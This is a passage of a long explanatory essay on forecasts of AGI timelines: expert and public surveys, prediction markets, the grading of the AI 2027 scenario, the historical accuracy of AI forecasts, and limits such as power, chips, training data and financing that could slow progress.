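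The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to the report, and that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier because of what the companies were already saying.

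### Asking people

Other forecasts come from asking many people and combining their answers. The largest such survey is the one Katja Grace ran of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts explains that some respondents give the year by which they think an event has a certain probability of happening, and others give the probability that it will happen by a certain year. Sarma and colleagues report that changes in wording within a single definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

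Portfolio reports that over four rounds of a survey of researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. AI Impacts published the last figure in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024, when the leading model was OpenAI's o1, which is 25 points below GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. They think they reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because the names came from journals and conferences where those companies now publish less.

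The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong records on short-range questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Its definition of AGI is demanding because the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

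On Metaculus, a website that pools public predictions, the median predicted date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In late July 2026 the site showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Metaculus needs questions with checkable answers, so it defines "AGI" by a list of tests. For the first general system, these include assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges who try to identify the machine. A system could pass every test and still be unable to run an office, which is one reason these dates are earlier than those from surveys.

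Investment is also a kind of forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, while the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. For 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. But companies may spend this much because they fear being beaten by a rival, and the firms that spend most also tend to announce the earliest dates, so their spending and their predictions are not independent evidence.

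| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Date of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI, able to automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, by set tests | None | July 2026 | Median August 2028 |
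| Metaculus | "First general AI system", by harder tests | None | July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Every task, better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption (wording of the 2023 round) | December 2024 | Median 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, 90th-percentile standard | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Median 2047 |
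| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, 90th-percentile standard | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | None stated | December 2024 | Median 2098 |

### Where the seventy years come from

The dates in the first and last rows are about seventy years apart, partly because they refer to different events. A system that can replace AI researchers may not be able to run a hospital. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because adoption can lag behind ability.

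Such differences cannot explain the survey's 56-year gap between tasks and occupations, since both questions concern what is feasible and a machine that could do every task could do every job. The paper on the 2023 round, quoted in Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, says the difference "would seem to be a framing effect" if both questions describe the same event. Zvi's alternative explanation is that people expect humans to keep at least one job for themselves, whatever machines can do.

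The headline date depends on how analysts handle the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* points out that the date for tasks gets far more publicity. It pooled answers to both questions from the 2023 round and got a median of 2073, against 2047 for tasks alone. The pooled date is not necessarily more accurate, since averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which group understood its question. But anyone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers should add that wording the question differently moves the date to 2098.

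Forecasts can also differ in the conditions they assume. The experts' median of 2050 covers only the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability for that was 80 per cent. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40 per cent, half of 80, and the chance reaches 50 per cent only after 2050. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would barely change a forecast for the whole of 2027, but a year's pause would change it considerably.

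Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Sacher and colleagues found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. The staff see models before the public does and use them more effectively. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff and 26 per cent of other Americans said it let them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less. But people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees profit if investors share their expectations. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what the newest models can do today, but weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do by 2030.

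The assumption about feedback, meaning how much each advance speeds up later research, may affect the forecast date most. Suppose a milestone is four equal steps away and each step now takes a year. Without feedback, the milestone is four years off. If every completed step lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast on the next, the four steps take 1, 0.67, 0.44 and 0.3 years, or 2.4 years in total. If each step is also 1.5 times as hard as the one before, the two effects cancel and the wait is four years again. A forecaster's opinion about the speed-up and the added difficulty can therefore affect the date more than all the benchmark results.

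### Three kinds of forecaster

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three archetypes. "Scaling maximalists" think that today's methods, with more compute, modest improvements and help from AI itself, will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues set out this view in the most detail, and Dario Amodei shares it.

"Paradigm shift advocates" believe that today's methods are not enough to reach AGI. Those who think a few targeted inventions would close the gap expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who see deeper faults, such as weak causal reasoning, expect it in the 2050s or later. Gary Marcus is near this sceptical end. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human level because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Even so, in 2024 he thought human-level AI might take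 only "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer.

Some researchers seem to expect AGI soon even though they think it requires a fundamental breakthrough, perhaps because they expect AI to help achieve it. In a small Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent of researchers said that AGI requires such a breakthrough, Playtech reports. Yet 66 per cent said that AGI already exists or is at most five years away, so at least 18 per cent must have given both answers.

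Sarma and colleagues think that the largest future training runs, costing $10 billion or more, could do the most to settle the dispute between these two camps. If the resulting models can handle problems unlike anything in their training, that would support the maximalists. If the models improve on benchmarks but still fail easily elsewhere, that would strengthen the case for a missing ingredient.

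"Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the technology and still expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists that illustrates this position. They gave a 14 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. Even then, they expected 59.3 per cent of the US working-age population to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with about 61.9 per cent at the time of the survey.

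## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took almost four times as long. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Simon was too hopeful again in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had some grounds for confidence, since he and Newell had already written a program that proved dozens of theorems from a standard work on logic. But he seems to have assumed that much the same methods would solve harder problems.

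Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like older ones that had already failed.

Famous failures are a biased sample, though, because people remember wild predictions better than cautious ones. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the old forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and thought that the hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers often exaggerated it. The old record is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't show that forecasters always expect progress too soon. Many recent forecasts have put advances later than they actually happened.

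### Benchmarks since 2025

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

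| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
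| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The June 2026 correction to FrontierMath may have raised the last score in the first row, but models had passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 a year early on the uncorrected problems.

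Todd took a side in the dispute he is judging and chose which forecasts to discuss, but he does report his own errors. The outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and two forecasts were much too low. He may also have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked respondents to estimate benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median estimate for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that the score would still be lower than that a year later. The survey estimates were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use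 (60 per cent against an actual 72.6), and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises.

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress translates into benchmark scores. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, if the slope is 0.2, a gain of 15 index points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 20. At 15 points a year, a score of 0.3 per cent rises to 5 per cent after one year, 51 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three. A forecaster who extends the first year's gain in a straight line expects about 10 per cent in the second year instead of 51.

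The misses are also less independent than they look in a table. If models in general improve faster than people expect, they will beat forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so several rows may reflect the same underestimate of general progress.

### The unsolved mathematics problem

The widest apparent miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at only 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

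In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof produced by one of the company's internal systems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI concludes that it can. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents found the 165-page proof, and that OpenAI spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

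Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but calls the result "not without controversy". The Clay institute recognises a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, stood for at least two years and won general acceptance among mathematicians, so it could not recognise this one before autumn 2028. The Lean check makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem the institute posed.

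The survey's median forecast was therefore probably wrong, though nobody has yet confirmed this. Other results point the same way. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, although the *Economist* article he cites attributes this claim to OpenAI. In late November, TheZvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had jointly proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem, also with a proof in Lean.

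If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, the median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. That forecast left some probability for earlier years, so one early success cannot show that the whole distribution was wrong, but few respondents can have thought 2026 likely. The researchers of 2024 allowed thirty years and seem to have been too late, whereas Simon and Newell were too early in allowing ten for a much vaguer mathematical achievement.

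### The economy so far

Forecasts about GDP and employment have been more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and so far there hasn't been one.

Sceptics can also point to a good record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and notes that agents did not become reliable that year. Like Todd, he scored his own predictions. Predictions that something will not happen within a year are also usually correct, so a long run of them tells us little about when it will happen. Marcus was right that agents would not become reliable in 2025 and apparently wrong about mathematics in 2026. Both results are compatible with AI improving quickly on problems with checkable answers.

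### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. It is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gives numerical predictions for specific dates. The project measures the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, with 100 per cent meaning on schedule. At 65 per cent, events that take a year in the scenario take about 18 months in reality.

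Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, is the clearest recent case of a benchmark falling short of forecasts. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed were also too optimistic, expecting 88 per cent by the end of the year when the result was 81.

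The grade depends heavily on how the authors calculate it. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised it from 65 per cent to 75 per cent. Progress on METR's 80 per cent time horizon was at 104 per cent of the pace of a central run of their model, but only 66 per cent of the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

Second Thoughts objects that the 65 per cent mostly reflects measures far from real ability, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the amount by which AI was speeding up AI research, was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Todd's figures support this. The scenario forecast revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

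In July the authors raised their preliminary estimate to 75 per cent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. The August grading left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from the change in what they counted. They also conceded that some predictions had clearly failed. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and a survey they had chosen to measure public interest in AI showed no increase.

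Uplift had lagged far behind the scenario, but in November it appeared to move ahead. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. The estimate is uncertain, but it surprised well-informed people. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam still thinks the scenario greatly overestimates the length of task that AI can handle in real research.

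### Medians that move later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past median dates for AGI from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. By AGI they mean roughly TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
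| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest entry is a rough estimate based on a single probability, 30 per cent by 2040. In November 2026 both men joined the forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone comes before TED-AI, so the new date does not belong in the table, but it is much closer to their earlier views.

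Lifland moved his forecast to an earlier date in 2022 after underestimating progress on two benchmarks. In July 2025 he moved it to a later one, after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's November 2026 report contradicted that expectation. The forecasts therefore moved by years in both directions depending on how much AI was expected to speed up research, which nobody had measured well.

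A forecast date can move later without the forecaster having made a mistake. Someone who sees a constant 10 per cent chance of AGI each year always has a median about six and a half years away, so the date moves a year later with every year that passes. This explains only part of Kokotajlo's change during 2025, when his median moved by about three and a half years.

Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing Kokotajlo's old mode, the single year he thought most likely, with a new median and reporting the difference as a delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had already moved to 2028 at publication, while his mode was still 2027. The two can be far apart. Someone who gives 5 per cent to 2026, 20 to 2027, 15 to 2028 and 10 to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, has a mode of 2027 and a median at the end of 2029.

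A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of his next revision, because if he could, he should make it now. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved earlier with every revision from 2018 to 2022, and later with every revision from February 2025 to January 2026. Runs like these can happen by chance, but they may also mean that he was slow to react to evidence. The question also changed in August 2026, to what would happen if work went as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for government intervention.

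Anyone who plans around one of these dates may find that it moves by several years in either direction within twelve months. The forecasters themselves say they cannot confidently predict a specific year. Their record gives little reason to either dismiss or rely on an early date.

### Predictions about the wider world

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) continues an annual review in which Benaich, an investor in AI companies, makes about ten predictions and grades them a year later. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) grades the previous ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. One hit was that a Chinese company would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, and Kimi K3 did so in July on a ranking for web development. Two of the misses were that a major retailer would make more than 5 per cent of its online sales through AI agents and that a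 video game generated by AI in real time would be the most watched on the streaming site Twitch.

The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits and attributes most of the misses to timing. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but that took until about 2022. It has also underestimated growth, as when it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off and the investment roughly doubled.

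Recent errors in forecasting AI benchmarks have mostly been underestimates. Forecasts of an economic transformation may not be too cautious in the same way, because they also depend on how people and firms will use the technology. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, entrants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The author warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Forecasts of adoption have been wrong in both directions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report from August that AI has changed radiologists' work without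 replacing them. But the revenue of AI companies and the use of AI at work both grew faster than most forecasters expected.

Anthropic made a more ambitious forecast, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6 per cent. The paper gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define "powerful AI" more precisely so that the prediction could be checked.

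## What could slow or stall progress?

A forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 assumes that recent progress continues without a break. AI research has had two long breaks, called AI winters, one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s into the 1990s.

### What caused the AI winters

In the 1950s and 1960s a few government agencies paid for most AI research, and researchers promised them quick results, including machine translation. In 1966 a US advisory committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government cut most of the funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for a British research council. He argued that programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities they had to search exploded as the problems grew. Britain then stopped funding AI research at all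 but a few universities, and the US defence research agency moved its money to projects with clearer military uses.

The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied thousands of rules engineers had written after interviewing specialists. These worked well in narrow areas, but new rules clashed with old ones, and the programs failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Many ran on expensive specialised computers, and the market for those computers collapsed in 1987 once ordinary machines were fast enough. In 1992 Japan ended its national AI project, the Fifth Generation, without reaching its most ambitious goals.

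AI developers could again miss their promises, funders could again grow nervous, and current methods could stop producing gains, as earlier ones did. The main difference today is that AI has many more paying customers. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year, mostly from people who find the present models useful. A programmer who loses faith in AGI will not stop using a tool that writes good code. But revenue is only partial protection, because expert systems had paying customers too, and today's companies are spending on the assumption that sales will keep growing fast. A sharp slowdown is therefore easier to imagine than another decade in which hardly anyone pays for AI.

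### The methods behind a smooth curve

The trend in AI ability looks smooth partly because new methods have arrived as older ones slowed. Until about 2024 most of the gains came from pre-training larger models on more text. This has steeply diminishing returns. Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute, which corresponds to

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

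where C is compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, one halving takes about eight and a half years.

In late 2024 developers turned to reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. At first this added almost nothing to training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

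Reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of longer reasoning, so developers could improve results by letting a model think longer each time someone used it. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from.

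| Benchmark | Gain with answers of equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share due to longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first of these tests, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's and cost about 30 times as much. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance stopped rising beyond a certain length of reasoning in every period it examined, although newer models levelled off at longer lengths and higher scores.

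Ord's comparison covers one pair of models, and two replies make the cost look less worrying. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, for example, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that bigger tasks take more work for people too. If a task costs ten times as much to do with an AI agent, but would also cost ten times as much in wages, the agent is no worse value than before.

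Agents are the latest method, and a company can run thousands of them at once, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes proof.

An invented example shows how such a sequence can look like a straight line. Suppose every method adds 8 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index in its first year, 4 in its second, 3 in its third and nothing afterwards. If a new method arrives every year, the index rises by 8 + 4 + 3, or 15 points a year, which is about the real rate. If one year brings no new method but they resume the year after, the index gains 7 points in the missed year, then 11, 12 and 15, and ends up exactly one year behind. If no further method ever arrives, the gains are 7, then 3, then zero. In both cases the index rises in a straight line until the year the method fails to appear, so the slowdown could not be predicted from the earlier trend.

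An old method can revive after stalling. Ord wrote in 2025 that pre-training scaling had stalled, but the later jump in OpenAI's perplexity figures suggests that it may have resumed.

### Electric power

A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take several years, often longer than building it, so some companies generate power on site with gas turbines. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand from data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, roughly a third of the average load on the US grid.

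A Stanford course page lists energy capacity as growing by 15 per cent a year and chip production by 45 per cent, and names energy as the tightest limit. These rough figures leave out the power AI companies could take from other users by outbidding them. The companies could afford to bid high because electricity costs little compared with building a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its running costs, including electricity, at $0.9 billion a year. The main difficulty is the time it takes to build power stations and lines. A lack of power already delays individual sites, and a reasonable guess is that it will hold back the whole industry between 2028 and 2030 if demand grows as McKinsey projects.

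### Chips and memory

Chips are already scarce. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, so they can lose money by buying too much or lose customers by buying too little.

Memory is a growing part of the chip supply problem. According to Epoch AI, the fast memory attached to AI chips made up 63 per cent of their component costs in 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. But the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could still support 33 million to 171 million agents at once, each using a leading model. If those agents were good enough, they could do a great deal of mental work, so a chip shortage would limit the growth of an AI-centred world but not rule it out.

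So far the leading AI companies have been able to increase their use of compute faster than chip production has grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that they use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can still expand by taking a larger share, but not for long. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute quadruples its use every year while the world total doubles, it will need all of it in a little over three years. Several companies growing like this would reach the limit sooner, so their growth should slow to the pace of chip production before 2030.

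### Training data

Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good, public, human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that it will run out between about 2027 and 2029. New writing helps little, since a year's books and papers add only a small amount to everything already written.

Running out of text would weaken pre-training without stopping it. Developers can train models on text written by other models, and reinforcement learning relies more on problems with checkable answers than on prose. What could replace human text is less clear where checking answers takes a lot of time or money. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord gives the example of an AI learning to run a café at a profit. To learn this the way models learn mathematics, it might first have to run 100,000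 unprofitable cafés.

### Investment that has to be repaid

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the world's AI computing. In mid-2026 their capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by about 23 per cent, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by The Next Web (2026). If those trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had nearly reached that point by the first quarter. Its operations brought in $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March, but it had only $1.2 billion left after investment, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

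A company that spends more cash than it earns has to draw on savings or outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. All five companies are profitable and all but Oracle hold large reserves, so they can sustain this spending for some time.

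Opinions differ on whether money is already the main limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. Those three companies rent out AI computing and have far less cash than Microsoft, so both descriptions may be accurate.

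Spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate past the end of the decade unless AI earns much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, and its spending has been quadrupling each year. Two more years of that growth would take it to $640 billion a year. That is more than half of the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect the largest cloud companies combined to invest in 2028, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The same analysts expect total investment to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay roughly flat until 2030.

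Even flat spending requires large returns. To recover one year's $1.1 trillion of construction spending over five years, without interest, investors need an extra $220 billion a year. That is more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, although some of the construction serves other businesses. Finance therefore looks likely to slow the growth of compute sometime between 2027 and 2029. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the current pace can last only until about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

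If investment levelled off, progress would slow but continue. The blog post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms (threefold a year) and better hardware (1.4-fold) would still multiply effective compute by about 4.2 a year, compared with about thirteenfold recently. A milestone that needs a thousand times more effective compute would then be 4.8 years away instead of 2.7. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic estimate, that after 2027–2029 the growth in training compute that recently took six years would take 20 to 25. This excludes better algorithms, which would shorten the wait.

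### Are current methods enough?

More compute will not help much if current methods cannot produce general intelligence. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Most respondents worked in universities, and public models trained to reason with reinforcement learning had been available for only a few months. Developers have since done more than scale up those approaches, so AGI could still arrive soon even if the 76 per cent were right about scaling.

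Yann LeCun thinks language models lack an internal model of the world. He proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns by observation and predicts abstract descriptions of what will happen rather than predicting the next word.

In talks in 2023 LeCun also argued that language models' errors must compound. If a model has probability e of making an error at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. At one error per thousand tokens, that chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back, and by 2026 agents were completing programming tasks that take people many hours. Those results have made this argument outdated, but they don't settle whether language models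 can learn how a café or a hospital works.

Ord's case for a slowdown combines several of these limits. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he wrote in February 2026 that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year" and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Epoch AI replies that his estimate of the poor returns from reinforcement learning comes from a few points on published charts with no numbers on one axis. It adds that a better training algorithm can more than double the gain from the same increase in compute.

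The slowdown he expected for 2026 has not appeared in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's November report on Anthropic. His forecast for 2027 and later could still prove right, and the financial figures give it some support.

In July Ord also doubted that AI had the creativity to open up new fields. He was impressed that an AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had linked before. But he considers it a greater achievement to invent a new subject, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. The Navier–Stokes proof two months later answered a question people had already posed, so it doesn't show that AI can open up a new field. Some sceptics quoted by Sarma and colleagues go further and suspect that current systems can't invent the designs that would have to replace them. In that case people would have to make the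 next breakthrough, and AI's help with programming would bring it forward only slightly.

### How a stall would change the forecast

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance that current methods will reach some milestone by the end of 2029. Otherwise, researchers will need a new idea, and she gives them a 10 per cent chance of finding it in each later year. The chance that the milestone has still not been reached t years after the end of 2029 is 0.4 × 0.9^t. Her median date for the milestone is before 2030, but her 90th percentile is early 2043.

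Then progress stalls in 2027. She becomes less confident that current methods are enough, putting the chance at 40 per cent. She also halves the yearly chance of finding a good idea to 5 per cent, because such ideas now look rarer. The stall delays her median by about four years, to the middle of 2033, and her 90th percentile by more than twenty, to 2064. She still expects the milestone eventually, unless the yearly chance fades or something stops the work for good.

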